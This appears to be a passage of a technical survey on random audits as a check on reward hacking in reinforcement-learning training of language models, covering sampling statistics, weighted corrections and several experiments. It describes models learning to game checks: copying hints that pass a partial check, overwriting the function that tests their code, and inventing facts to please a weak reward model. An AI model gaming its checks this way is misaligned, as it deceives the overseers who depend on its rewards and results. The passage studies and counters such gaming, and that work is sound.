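Financial auditors decide in advance on a tolerable rate, the highest failure rate they could accept, and on how much sampling risk to take, meaning the risk that the sample leads them to approve something they should reject or reject something they should approve. If the tolerable rate is 5% and developers approve a system only when 59 audits find no failures, they would approve a system with a 5% failure rate less than 5% of the time. But they would also reject a system with a 1% failure rate 45% of the time, because at least one failure in 59 audits is still quite likely. Allowing one failure in 93 audits gives the same protection against approving a system with a 5% failure rate and cuts wrongful rejections to 24%. The extra 34 audits cost $170, which is probably less than another round of training.

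The developers estimate the failure rate as the share of audited runs that failed. With n audits and a true failure rate of h, the standard error is √(h(1 − h)/n), so 400 audits of a system with a 16% failure rate give an estimate within about 3.6 percentage points of the truth 95% of the time. Comparing two versions of a system requires more audits. For an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 16% to 11% at the usual 5% significance level, the developers need about 730 audits of each version.

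Real benchmarks differ widely in the share of tasks needed to decide which of two agents is better. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) replayed completed benchmark results and found that 15% of the tasks would have supported the same verdict for AppWorld, while SWE-bench Verified needed 90%. For SWE-bench Lite, even 95% was not enough under the paper's main rule. On another benchmark, running the cheapest tasks first could miss the evidence needed for a decision. Developers who audit whichever runs are easiest to grade could miss evidence in the same way.

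A cheap automatic judge can stretch the budget if audits measure its errors. In *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair* (2026), the judge's verdicts agreed with human ones on 89 to 91 of 100 patches from each of four trained versions of a coding agent. The judge accepted 91.7% of good patches (its sensitivity) and rejected 88.5% of bad ones (its specificity). These figures give a corrected success rate:

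true rate = (observed rate − (1 − specificity)) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For two of the versions, the correction changed the observed success rates of 48% and 53% to 45.5% and 51.7%, widening the gap from 5 points to 6.2. Dividing by 0.802 also increases the random error by about a quarter, and the correction is only right if the judge makes the same kinds of errors on both versions. Similar agreement across versions supports this assumption but doesn't quite prove it. A corrected average also doesn't show which patches are bad, and that information is needed in training to discourage the right attempts.

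### Turning audits into a training signal

Inverse-probability weighting gives the model a reward that is right on average even though most runs go unaudited. Let H be 1 if a run fails the whole-task grade and 0 if it passes, and let Z be 1 if the developers audit it. They record

X = Z · H / p

An unaudited run gets 0. At p = 0.05, an audited failure gets 20 because it represents itself and nineteen unaudited failures. Since Z is 1 with probability p, the expected value of X is H for each run and h over all runs.

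The variance follows in two steps. X equals 1/p with probability hp and 0 otherwise, so the average of X² is hp/p², or h/p. Subtracting the square of the mean gives

Var(X) = h/p − h²

With h = 0.3, the variance is 0.21 when the developers audit every run, 1.11 when they audit a quarter of them, and 5.91 when they audit one in twenty.

In training, this noise enters the gradient through the advantages, because most failing runs count as successes and a few count as very large failures. At p = 0.05, the random error in the failure signal is about 5.3 times as large as with full auditing. The developers could restore the precision by sampling 28 times as many attempts, but auditing a twentieth of those would take 1.4 times as many audits as grading every original attempt. Random auditing therefore saves money only if training can tolerate the noise. It often can, because each step is small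 and errors partly cancel over hundreds of steps.

The cancellation is exact only for a simple average of gradients. Li and colleagues prove that if the trainer subtracts the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation, weighted rewards give the same expected gradient as a full audit. They also note that with common training tools, such as clipping large gradients, the effects of noise don't average out.

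The result no longer holds when advantages are divided by the standard deviation. In the group of eight sales runs, suppose a mismatched run should score 0 instead of 1 and the developers audit single attempts with p = 0.05. For the score to average 0, a caught mismatch must score 1 − 1/0.05 = −19. Without the division, the mismatched run's advantage averages −0.81 over audited and unaudited cases, as it would under a full audit. With the division, the score of −19 becomes an advantage of only −2.47, the lowest possible in a group of eight, while an unaudited mismatch has an advantage of 0.54. The average is then 0.95 × 0.54 − 0.05 × 2.47, or +0.39, compared with −2.34 under a full audit. Because this average is positive, training with the weighted audit would reinforce mismatched runs instead of discouraging them.

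When an audit catches one failure, the uncaught failures in the same group still get a positive advantage. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, four of eight attempts are failures that pass the partial check, and the other four fail it. Catching one of the first four lowers the group average so much that the three uncaught ones get an advantage of +0.59 each. That is less than the +0.94 they would get without an audit, but more than the +0.17 given to each attempt that fails the partial check.

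### Getting more from each audit

The developers can audit suspicious runs more often, provided they keep some chance of auditing the rest. Suppose a simple rule flags a quarter of the passing sales runs, perhaps because the column header mentions thousands. If 60% of the flagged runs and about 7% of the others are wrong, the overall failure rate is 20%. With 100 random audits, the standard error of the estimated failure rate is 4 points. It falls to 3.1 points if the developers treat the two groups as separate strata and audit 40 flagged runs and 60 others.

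For the weighted training signal, the best audit probability within a stratum is proportional to the square root of its failure rate. With an overall audit rate of 5%, this means auditing 10% of flagged runs and 3.3% of the others, which reduces the variance from 3.96 to 2.96. The gain is useful but modest, even with a fairly good flag. Auditing only flagged runs would miss a quarter of the failures. The audit rate for unflagged runs must also be high enough to satisfy the deterrence condition, or training may shift the shortcut to those runs.

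*Evaluating More with Less* (2026) compares fourteen ways of choosing benchmark tasks for agents. It scores how well each one finds failures early and, separately, how well it estimates the success rate. A sample with a disproportionate share of failures is good for finding them, but its raw average overstates how common they are, so the developers must weight each result to correct the estimate.

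*The AI Disclosure Paradox* (2026), a study of what companies write about AI in their filings, sampled unevenly when checking a model's labels. In a pilot of 2,000 passages, annotators checked 120 of the 223 that the model had labelled positive, but only 59 of the 1,740 that had received no positive vote from it. Each checked passage therefore represents about two passages in the first group and about 29 in the second, so a single unexpected result in the second group can move the estimate a lot. For a quantity unrelated to the grouping, the pilot's 200 checks are equivalent to about 77 equally weighted ones, according to the usual formula for effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is the weight of each check.

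The study kept its sampling probabilities, and developers need to keep theirs too. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) used weights to correct for a sample limited to problems that a model had answered correctly. Nobody had set each problem's probability of inclusion in advance, so the paper estimated it from the number of steps in the problem. The weighted result was 56.4%, compared with 50.7% measured directly on all the problems, and the weights removed only 23% of the original bias. Random audits avoid this difficulty if developers record the sampling probability p for every run.

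A larger gain comes from predicting each grade cheaply and using audits to correct the predictions. If m is the predicted value of H, the developers record

X = m + (Z/p) · (H − m)

The average is still correct however bad the prediction is. The variance becomes h(1 − h) + ((1 − p)/p) · E[(H − m)²], where E[(H − m)²] is the prediction's average squared error. A judge that is wrong on 10% of runs, about the error rate in the code-repair study, gives the following results for h = 0.3.

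| Audit probability | Variance without predictions | Variance with the judge's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 25% | 1.11 | 0.51 |
| 5% | 5.91 | 2.11 |

The partial check can't supply the prediction for runs that pass it, because it predicts success for all of them. For these runs, m is always 0 and the formula reduces to plain weighting. The prediction has to come from something that separates good passing runs from bad ones.

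### Correcting the advantages of a whole group

The same idea can repair the sign error under group normalisation if developers apply the weight to advantages instead of rewards. Nazmus Sakib, Sadif Ahmed and Nafiu Rahman proposed this in an October 2026 blog post, *Audit the group, not the patch*. They asked how well partial audits can estimate the training signal that a full test suite would give coding agents. According to Li and colleagues, the three worked from fixed runs and trained no model. They compared auditing single attempts with auditing all attempts at one task, and also compared weighting rewards with weighting advantages.

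In the group-level version, the trainer first computes normalised advantages from the partial check. With probability q, it then audits every passing attempt in the group and computes the advantages again from the corrected rewards. The advantage it uses for attempt i is

Âᵢ = Aᵢ(partial) + (Z/q) · [Aᵢ(full) − Aᵢ(partial)]

where Z is now 1 if the developers audit the group. Z/q averages 1, so Âᵢ averages Aᵢ(full), the advantage under a full audit. The normalisation happens before the weighting, so it no longer distorts the average. Li and colleagues derive the variance:

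Var(Âᵢ) = ((1 − q)/q) · [Aᵢ(full) − Aᵢ(partial)]²

Auditing a group therefore adds noise only to attempts whose advantages would change under a full audit. If a caught mismatch scores 0, the advantages in the sales group are as follows.

| Kind of run | Partial checks only | Full audit | Used if audited, q = 25% | Used if audited, q = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound (5 runs) | +0.54 | +0.54 | +0.54 | +0.54 |
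| Unit mismatch (1 run) | +0.54 | −2.34 | −11.0 | −57.1 |
| One part failed (2 runs) | −1.62 | −0.18 | +4.1 | +27.2 |

The averages are now right, but individual updates vary widely. At q = 5%, an audited group pushes the model strongly towards runs in which a component failed its own test, and it takes many unaudited groups to cancel that push. The standard deviation of the mismatched run's advantage is 12.6 at q = 5% and 5.0 at q = 25%. In one of the two environments where Li and colleagues trained with this correction, it suppressed undetected failures but lowered accuracy.

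Auditing whole groups suits the correction because an advantage compares an attempt with its siblings, so the trainer can't compute Aᵢ(full) without their grades. But it estimates the failure rate less precisely than the same number of independent audits would. If failures among attempts at the same task have a correlation of 0.5, groups of eight multiply the variance of the estimate by 1 + 7 × 0.5 = 4.5, so 400 audits give about as much information as 89 independent ones. Developers can use the same grades for both purposes, but they shouldn't count them as 400 independent audits when they report the failure rate.

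The best audit probability, q, varies between groups. Auditing a group with k passing attempts takes k grades, so for a fixed budget the total variance is smallest when q is proportional to √(D/k), where D is the squared change in advantages that the developers expect from a full audit. Sakib and colleagues favoured groups with more passing attempts to reduce variance. When Li and colleagues chose weights for the same purpose on their own data, the audit probabilities fell as the number of passes rose. Both can be right, because D depends on where the undetected failures are.

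Sakib and colleagues' coding runs are closer to long agent work than the single responses in most audit research, and a full test suite is a reasonable whole-task grade for them. However, the runs are attempts at one software task rather than the work of a team of separately trained components. Developers who train the cleaner alone must run the calculator and the reporter on all its passing tables in an audited group. As calculated earlier, about 14% of the good tables would still lead to a wrong report because of another component, so auditing could not remove all the noise from the cleaner's advantages, even with q = 1.

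## Checking one part and auditing the whole at random: a digit-replacement experiment

Moya and colleagues, whose proof about training records appeared in the previous section, also tested random audits on a language model. Their task has six parts. The reward depends on one part, and an audit grades all six.

Each prompt gives a rule that replaces each 1 and each 2 with a pair of digits. If 1 becomes 21 and 2 becomes 12, the input 122112 becomes 21 12 12 21 21 12. The whole-task grade requires all six pairs to be right. The partial check covers only the last pair, so it amounts to a subtask reward for one of the six parts.

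The prompt also includes a hint, which has the right last pair but at least one error before it. A model that copies the hint passes the partial check with a wrong answer. To teach their model, Qwen2-0.5B, this shortcut, the researchers trained it on demonstrations before reinforcement learning. About 30% of the demonstrations solved the task, 30% copied the hint and 40% got the last digit wrong. After this training, 30.5% of the model's answers to test prompts were correct and 39.1% were undetected failures.

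GRPO then ran for 20 rounds, with eight answers to each of two prompts per round. With the partial check as the only reward, the share of answers that passed it rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. Both trends appeared in all five training runs. A second set of runs, which started from a different mix of demonstrations, ended with 0.5% of answers correct.

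The biggest difference from decomposed agent work is that the six replacements don't depend on each other. A developer who checked all six pairs would have the whole-task grade, whereas the sales report can be wrong even when all four components pass their tests. Another difference is that one model writes the whole answer in a single response. The experiment is closer to the job in which nobody assigned the core module than to the mismatch between the cleaner and the calculator. There may be no experiment closer to agent work. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of faulty automatic checks and found no training experiment on checks of agent work.

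### Two definitions of correctness that fit one record

Suppose the developers keep a complete record of the GRPO run, with every prompt, answer, partial-check result and parameter update. Two definitions of correctness fit the partial check equally well. An accepted answer is correct under the first if it follows the rule throughout, and under the second, perversely, if it breaks the rule somewhere. Under both, every rejected answer is wrong and some accepted answers can be wrong.

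As the previous section explained, training never uses correctness, so the record is the same under both definitions and can't show whether undetected failures exist. It also can't show which accepted answers are failures. If a program reads the record and labels an accepted answer as correct or incorrect, its label is right under one definition and wrong under the other, even if it is told that failures exist. Guessing at random doesn't help, because the program's chances of error under the two definitions add up to one.

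The same swap shows that no adjustment to the training that uses only the record can guarantee an improvement. An adjustment that makes failures rarer and correct answers more common under the first definition does the reverse under the second. This limit also applies to a standard safeguard, the penalty for drifting away from the original model, which restricts how far behaviour moves but doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones.

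Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues proved an earlier result of this kind in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017). In their example, a robot gets a high reward for standing in the shower, perhaps because of a fault in the reward. If it bakes cakes instead, the reward for cakes might be the faulty one. The robot can't tell which reward is faulty from the observed rewards without some assumption about what faults are possible.

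Ten million more results from the last-pair check would lengthen both records but leave them identical. Checking a different part does add information, and in the digit task, checks on the other five pairs would settle which answers are correct. More tests of the separate components wouldn't settle correctness for the sales report, because the mismatch only shows when the cleaner's table goes into the calculator. But a single whole-task grade of a hint-copying answer rules out every definition that counts that answer as correct.

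The proof doesn't rule out a monitor that knows something about the task, because anyone who can read the replacement rule will dismiss the second definition.

### When undetected failures take over

The partial check gives correct answers and undetected failures the same reward, so it isn't obvious why one kind should crowd out the other. The reason is that both depend on the same parameters. Let C, U and R be the directions in parameter space that most quickly raise the log-probability of correct answers, undetected failures and rejected answers. Let h be the share of accepted answers that are failures. For very small training steps, Moya and colleagues show that this share grows exactly when

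h · |U − C|² + (U − C) · (C − R) > 0

The first term is never negative. Failures contribute to the training signal in proportion to how common they are, so training reinforces them more strongly as their share grows. The second term is positive if the changes that turn rejected answers into correct ones also favour failures over correct answers. It can also be negative, in which case it counteracts the growth in failures.

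The researchers tested this on a contextual bandit, a much simpler learner that picks from a fixed list of answers to each prompt. In one version, |U − C|² starts at 4 and the second term at −1, so the share of failures grows at first if it is above 25%. Correctness rose along with the reward when that share started at 10%, and fell throughout when it started at 50%. When the share started at 30%, correctness rose at first, while many more answers were passing the check, and fell later as failures became dominant. A developer who spot-checked correctness early in that run would have seen only improvement.

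The starting share of failures doesn't determine the outcome alone. When the researchers changed the rejected answers so that the second term started at −3, a run with the same 30% of failures improved throughout. In the digit task, failures were more common than correct answers at both starting points and came to dominate both times. That fits the theory, but including a start with correct answers in the majority would have made the test better.

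Correctness collapsed under the last-pair check because the check's errors weren't random. Copying the hint passes every time, so the model can learn to do it. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) presents a rival theory in which the check errs at random. In that theory, wrong answers die out as long as the check accepts correct work more often than wrong work, and errors only slow this down. The last-pair check easily met that condition at the start, when it accepted every correct answer and about 56% of the wrong ones, so the theory predicts the wrong result here. In their survey, Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a model can exploit an error matters more than how often the error occurs.

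Undetected failures can also stay at a constant level for a long time. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on programming problems, using the few tests that came with each problem. Those tests accept some wrong programs, and roughly half of the suspicious programs that earned a reward in the main model's runs were wrong. Yet their share did not grow over 400 steps, and the main model ended only 0.2 percentage points behind a version trained on a much larger set of tests. The wrong programs mostly looked like real attempts to solve the problem, with different bugs. Copying a hint earns a reward on every prompt, while a bug that one problem's tests miss is probably useless on the next problem. The unit mismatch in the sales report is more like copying a hint, because the same choice of unit passes the cleaner's test every quarter.

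### The audit correction, step by step

Moya and colleagues keep the ordinary reward and add a second movement of the parameters, based on audits. Each round works as follows.

1. The model writes its 16 answers, the partial check reads the last pair of each, and the trainer audits every accepted answer with probability p.
2. The trainer estimates the direction that makes undetected failures likelier. It gives each audited failure a score of 1/p, the inverse-probability weight, and every other answer 0. It compares each score with the average for the other seven answers to the same prompt, multiplies the difference by ∇ log π for that answer, and averages the results. Call this direction v.
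3. It estimates the direction that raises the pass rate in the same way, using the partial-check results as scores. Call this direction g.
4. It removes from v the component that would change the pass rate, which leaves v − (g·v / g·g) g.
5. It takes the ordinary GRPO step and then moves the parameters against the direction left over from step 4.

Step 4 is there because training against undetected failures can also make correct answers rarer, since both have the right format and the right last pair. Suppose a model had only two parameters. Raising the first by one unit makes correct answers and failures each 3 points more common, perhaps because the model gets the last pair right more often. Raising the second, which controls copying, by one unit adds 1 point of failures and removes 1 point of correct answers. The failure direction is then (3, 1). Moving against it lowers the first parameter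 by 3 units and the second by 1, which removes 10 points of failures but also 8 points of correct answers. The pass-rate direction is (6, 0). Removing that component from the failure direction leaves (0, 1), so the correction only lowers the second parameter by one unit, which turns 1 point of failures into 1 point of correct answers.

In general, accepted answers are either correct or failures. If the pass rate stays the same while failures fall, correct answers must rise by the same amount. This reasoning requires a check that never rejects correct work. Suppose instead that the cleaner's test accepts only thousands and the calculator always misreads them. Every accepted table then leads to a failure, so under full auditing the failure direction and the pass-rate direction are the same, and step 4 leaves no correction. The plain correction would still push the cleaner towards dollars.

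### Results with the language model

The table gives the averages over five runs for the start that was 30.5% correct. "Unprojected" means that the trainer skipped step 4.

| Training | Audit probability | Correct | Passes the partial check | Undetected failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 30.5% | 69.5% | 39.1% |
| Partial check only | – | 2.2% | 99.4% | 97.2% |
| Projected correction | 100% | 97.2% | 98.9% | 1.7% |
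| Projected correction | 50% | 93.9% | 99.1% | 5.2% |
| Projected correction | 25% | 95.2% | 99.5% | 4.4% |
| Unprojected correction | 100% | 98.4% | 99.7% | 1.2% |
| Unprojected correction | 50% | 97.2% | 99.1% | 1.9% |
| Unprojected correction | 25% | 96.1% | 99.5% | 3.4% |

With the projected correction, auditing a quarter of accepted answers took 72 audits per run on average, compared with 293 for full auditing, and kept about 97% of the gain in correctness. The pass rate ended near 99% in every case, so someone watching only the reward couldn't have told the model that was 2% correct from the ones that were over 90% correct.

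Projection made less difference than the theory might suggest. The unprojected correction ended slightly ahead at all three audit probabilities, although the gaps were small compared with the variation between runs. Projection helped early on. With full auditing, correctness after five rounds was 85.0% with projection and 65.6% without it. Part of that lead may come from more audits, because the trainer only audits answers that pass, and the pass rate dipped in most of the unprojected runs. For a long training run, a developer could reasonably start with the simpler, unprojected version.

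The good result at 25% also depends on how step 5 sets the corrective move. The trainer takes only the direction from the audits and fixes the length, making the move at least as long as the ordinary step. When every accepted answer has the same audit probability, fixing the length cancels the factor 1/p. A round whose audits find one failure gets as large a correction as a round whose audits find ten. Auditing less often makes the direction noisier and leaves more rounds with no correction, but it doesn't shrink the corrections that are made. With a fixed penalty F, cutting the audits to a quarter would cut the average loss to a quarter, and the shortcut might again be worth taking. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a fixed penalty would still work at 25%.

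The strength of the push may also explain why another experiment needed accurate checks much more often. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic with a check that wrongly accepted any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the models put it before mostly sound working, and accuracy stopped improving. When it was "python", they wrote code with made-up output, and accuracy collapsed. The researchers then used a true check in place of the faulty one on some training steps. Doing this on every tenth step overcame most of the stagnation, but preventing the collapse required it on every second step. Nothing opposed the faulty reward between those steps, whereas in the digit task the correction could act in any round in which an audit found a failure.

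An audit probability of 25% is still five times the 5% used in the cost estimate for the sales report. At 5%, the trainer in the digit task would have audited fewer than one answer per round on average. Larger batches would raise that number, but nobody has tried them on this task.

### Fresh audits and a fixed audited set

In the language-model runs, the trainer drew a new random sample in every round, so any accepted answer could be audited. In the bandit, Moya and colleagues also tried auditing a fixed set of answers. They chose the set before training, revealed whether those answers were correct, and never graded the others. When the set covered a small fraction of the failures, many remained at the end of training. Wider coverage reduced them, and in a version with a small neural network it brought them close to zero.

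Auditing a fixed set leaves gaps because training never directly penalizes failures outside the set. Training can still suppress such a failure if the failure shares enough parameters with audited ones, but it can also make the failure more likely. If the developers of the sales report always audited the same few shops, a mismatch that arises only in another shop's currency could persist indefinitely.

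Fixed sets may also go out of date. Gupta and Joshi cite a model that judged answers without a reference solution and rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. That measurement was not made during reinforcement learning, so it only suggests what may happen as a model improves in training. A fresh sample at least consists of failures the model being trained is producing now.

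The two experiments don't measure how much of the benefit comes from freshness. The fixed-set correction used no inverse-probability weights and no fixed length, so covering an eighth of the failures also made it roughly an eighth as strong at the start. A stronger correction against the same audited answers might have removed more of the unaudited ones. The bandit also used exact gradients, while the language model used noisy estimates from 16 answers. A fair comparison would train one model both ways, with the same number of audits and correction strength. Later experiments test audits aimed at particular groups of attempts, which fall between these two designs because the trainer can keep changing its targets.

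### Audit mistakes and new shortcuts

Every audit in the digit task was right, since a program can compute the correct answer. A judge of long agent work will make mistakes, and *Steering RL Training* gives some idea of the damage they can do. In that experiment, Qwen3-4B could pass programming problems by overwriting the function that tested its code. Without intervention, the trained models did so 79% of the time. A penalty based on exact labels cut this to about zero without hurting their programming. When the researchers flipped some labels so that only 90% were right, one of three runs still learned to overwrite the function, and the average rate was 15%. Penalties based on less accurate labels also made the models worse at programming, probably because they punished parts of honest solutions.

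Overall accuracy doesn't predict the result very well, though. A detector that read the model's internal activations was right on only 80% of answers during training, yet penalties based on it eliminated the cheating. Random and consistent mistakes may have quite different effects on an audit, as they do on a partial check.

The short training run is a more serious limit. Qwen3-4B attempted the trick in only 0.09% of answers before training, and it took 80 to 100 steps of 256 answers each, more than 20,000 answers in total, before it attempted it regularly. The digit experiment used 320 answers per run, and its model had already learned the shortcut from the demonstrations. The experiment shows that audits can quickly remove a common failure, but it is much too short to show whether a model that has stopped copying hints would later find another way to get the last pair right and the rest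 wrong.

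## Frequent small penalties compared with rare large ones

In the digit task, the trainer fixed the size of each correction, so auditing less often didn't make it smaller. Developers who use an ordinary penalty have to choose the audit rate p and the penalty F together, and by Becker's argument only their product matters. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* tested this in training by holding p × F at 1 in three settings: audits of 2% of responses with a penalty of 50, 5% with a penalty of 20, and 20% with a penalty of 5.

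The experiment measured how well a small model answers general requests in writing. The model wrote each answer in a single response, so there were no components, handovers or subtask rewards. The setup resembles the sales report only because it has a score that is easy to obtain but can rise while the work gets no better, and a more reliable score that is harder to obtain.

### The two scores and the audit formula

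Both scores came from reward models, which are language models trained on pairs of responses to give the better one a higher number. The small reward model had 1.7 billion parameters, the same number as the model being trained, and picked the better response in about 80% of new pairs. The trusted score was the average of the scores from two reward models with 8 billion parameters each. The researchers expressed all scores on one scale, in standard deviations.

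Without audits, the model learned to score well with a reward model that can't check facts and gives higher scores to confident details. When asked about laws, studies and companies that don't exist, the model made up an answer 83% of the time before this training and 97% afterwards. By the end, 41% of the gain in this reward model's score had no matching gain in the trusted score. The trusted score levelled off but didn't collapse, probably because the training also penalised drift away from the original model.

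Training ran for 600 steps with 64 prompts per step and eight responses to each, which is slightly more than the training run priced for the sales report. An unaudited response earned its cheap score s. An audited response with trusted score t earned

R = t − F · max(0, s − t − τ)

The difference s − t is the amount by which the cheap model overrates the response. The paper calls it rent, economists' term for income not backed by anything of value. An audit always replaces the cheap score with the trusted one, but it adds a penalty only when the overrating exceeds the tolerance τ. Because 90% of the original model's responses were within τ, the penalty applies only to unusually large overrating. Here F is the penalty per unit of overrating above τ, whereas in earlier sections it was a flat amount.

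Suppose the tolerance τ is 1, and the cheap model gives a response a score of 2 when its trusted score is 0.5. The cheap model overrates the response by 1.5, which is 0.5 above the tolerance. The response earns 2 without an audit, but with one it earns −24.5 if F is 50, −9.5 if F is 20 and −2 if F is 5.

Audits made the trusted score part of the reward, so it was no longer an impartial measure of the result. For the final comparison, two judge models from a different family, Gemma 4, compared each trained model's responses with the original model's on 300 prompts. Each judge was given every pair in both orders because such judges tend to favour one position. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the judges preferred the trained model.

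### Results

The figures are averages over three training runs, or two for full auditing. A negative number in the last column means the trusted score rose more than the cheap score.

| Audit probability | Penalty | Win rate | Cheap-score gain without a matching trusted gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audits | – | 0.666 | 41% |
| 2% | 50 | 0.672 | 20% |
| 5% | 20 | 0.709 | 21% |
| 20% | 5 | 0.714 | 11% |
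| 5% | None | 0.680 | 37% |
| 100% | None | 0.757 | −26% |

Across the three splits, the win rate rose by 0.039 for each tenfold increase in audit probability, with a 95% interval from 0.016 to 0.065. The researchers had decided beforehand that an interval above zero would favour frequent audits, and that one within 0.03 of zero would fit Becker's prediction. The slope was nearly the same for each judge alone.

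Almost all of the gain came between audit rates of 2% and 5%, which a single slope doesn't show. Going from 5% to 20% added only 0.005, which is small compared with the differences between the three runs at 5%. At the sales report's prices, auditing at 2%, 5% and 20% would cost $25,600, $64,000 and $256,000. The experiment gives stronger evidence against very rare audits than for very frequent ones.

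Teodorescu, Plonsky and colleagues (2021) found a similar pattern in people in *Frequency of enforcement is more important than the severity of punishment*. In four experiments, 816 participants repeatedly had a chance to break a rule. With the same expected fine, frequent small fines prevented more violations than rare large ones. The advantage was greatest when inspections were rarest, and it disappeared at moderate inspection rates. The usual explanation is that people who learn from experience give rare events too little weight. That explanation doesn't carry over directly to a training algorithm, which applies every penalty at full size.

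### What the penalty itself added

Frequent audits also give the model more trusted scores to learn from, which could improve it without any deterrence. To test this, the researchers audited 5% of responses with no penalty, so an audited response just received its trusted score. The win rate was 0.680, only 0.014 above training without audits. They infer that most of the effect comes from deterrence rather than the extra information.

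At a 5% audit rate that is a fair reading, since adding the penalty raised the win rate by a further 0.029, about two thirds of the total gain. But this doesn't explain why 20% did better than 2%, because a 20% audit rate supplies four times as much of the trusted score as the control did. The control and the full-audit runs both had no penalty, so they can be used to estimate the win rate at 20% without one. A straight line between the two results gives about 0.69, and a line on the logarithmic scale that the researchers used for their own slope gives about 0.72. The measured rate with the penalty was 0.714, so the penalty may have added little or nothing at that audit rate.

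The formula also makes the three splits unequal. Suppose a response is already above the tolerance, and the model finds a way to raise its cheap score by one unit without improving it. If nobody audits the response, it gains 1. If somebody does, it loses F. The average change is

(1 − p) − pF

With pF = 1, this equals −p.

| Audit probability | Penalty | Average change in reward | Standard deviation of the change |
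|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 | −0.02 | 7.1 |
| 5% | 20 | −0.05 | 4.6 |
| 20% | 5 | −0.20 | 2.4 |

The product of 1 therefore puts all three splits close to the point where further overrating stops raising the expected reward, and the margin beyond that point is ten times as large at 20% as at 2%. Becker's prediction is about equal average penalties, and these aren't quite equal once the penalty includes the score a response would have received without an audit. A cleaner test would let audited responses keep that score and subtract only the fine.

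The margins are small next to the gain of 1 that overrating brings without audits, so all three splits remove the whole incentive to go far past the tolerance. This fits the last column of the results table, where audits at 2% and 5% cut the unmatched part of the gain to about the same level, 20% and 21%. Rare severe penalties did deter in this sense, but mostly by lowering the cheap score. The trusted score ended about where it would have without audits, and the judges saw hardly any improvement.

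### Noise from rare penalties

The other explanation is that large penalties disrupt learning. The trainer used a relative of GRPO called RLOO, which Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) popularised for language models in *Back to Basics*. It compares each response with the average of the others to the same prompt and doesn't divide by the standard deviation:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (sum of the other K − 1 rewards) / (K − 1)

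In a group of eight, every response scores 2 before auditing, and an audit catches the overrated one from the example above. With a penalty of 50, its reward is −24.5 and its advantage is −26.5. The other seven each get an advantage of +3.8, although some of them may be overrated too. With a penalty of 5, the caught response's advantage is −4 and the others each get +0.57.

The most negative advantage in the experiment was −28.7 with audits at 2%, −7.5 at 20%, and −1.3 without audits. At the start of training, about one response in ten exceeded the tolerance, so a step with 512 responses produced roughly one penalty at 2% and ten at 20%. With the rarer audits, a few penalised responses therefore dominated the updates, and the researchers attribute part of the benefit of frequent audits to this.

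Ahmadian and colleagues argued that noisy updates are rarely a practical problem when training starts from a capable language model, and in their tests the noisiest setting earned the most reward. But the noise in those tests came from ordinary rewards, with no rare values twenty times larger than the rest.

Li and colleagues provide more direct evidence that noise can do damage. In the coding environment where the group-level correction lowered accuracy, it left the model 8.0 to 11.5 points less accurate on new problems than their own, less noisy audit rule did. A real full audit gives the same average update as the correction but stayed within about two points of their rule, so the average update didn't cause the drop. Spreading the audits differently across groups recovered most of the loss in one run, although Li and colleagues didn't identify which part of the randomness was harmful.

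Noise seems a likelier cause than weak deterrence for the difference between 2% and 5% in the writing experiment. Weak deterrence should have produced more overrating at 2%, but overrating was equally low at both. This evidence is not conclusive, because only the judges found a difference between the two sets of responses (the trusted reward models rated them almost equally, at 1.72 and 1.71), and the runs at 5% varied more than the others. Training at 2% with ten times as many responses per step would help identify the cause. Each update would then contain about as many penalties as at 20%, though each penalty would still be ten times larger. If the gap to the 5% runs closed, noise would be the cause.

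### Whether a better trainer could make rare penalties work

Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, would reduce the extreme advantages. But *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that it also makes the update insensitive to the scale of the rewards. This is why raising the penalty from 2 to 50 had little effect in the earlier sales-report example. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that with learned reward models, the division also magnifies small, mostly meaningless differences between scores, and that removing it improved the quality and variety of responses.

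In a coding experiment by Li and colleagues, auditing 20% of the attempts that passed the partial check, with a penalty of 6, brought undetected failures below 0.3% in two runs. Auditing 10% with a penalty of 15 worked less well, even though the expected penalty was higher (1.5 instead of 1.2). Undetected failures fell to about 2%, slowly rose back to 10%, and reached 45% soon after the researchers continued the run. The trainer divided by the standard deviation, which removed much of the larger penalty's extra effect on the model.

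When Li and colleagues instead multiplied the correction by 3.1 after the division, a 10% audit rate was enough, and undetected failures ended at 0.04%. This was a single 40-step run, and it didn't test random audits because the trainer chose which groups to audit. But it shows that a larger correction can sometimes replace more frequent audits. Becker's trade-off may partly hold in training if the added severity affects the update without dominating it.

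### Random audits and audits triggered by a threshold

The writing experiment also compared random audits with audits of suspicious responses. A response counted as suspicious if the first reward model scored it much higher than a second low-compute reward model from a different family did. The trainer audited every such response, with a penalty of 20. The researchers set the threshold for the score difference so that it would select 5% of the original model's responses.

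These targeted audits produced a win rate of 0.731, compared with 0.709 for random audits at 5%. The difference of 0.023 has an interval from −0.010 to 0.053, so it could be due to chance. The targeted audits also cost more than planned, because training widened the disagreement between the two cheap models and the audit rate drifted up to 8.2%. In the sales example, the same drift would raise the bill from $64,000 to about $105,000. Developers set the rate of random audits directly, so it doesn't drift.

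Random auditing at 5% added 0.0028 to the win rate per thousand audits, and targeted auditing added 0.0026. The researchers conclude that random audits are as efficient as targeted ones, but this depends on the random audit rate. At 20%, random auditing added only about 0.0008 per thousand audits and ended with a lower win rate than targeted auditing, despite using 2.4 times as many audits. With an audit budget of 8%, targeted auditing would probably have been the better choice according to the judges, but the trusted reward models scored the targeted runs no higher than the runs without audits.

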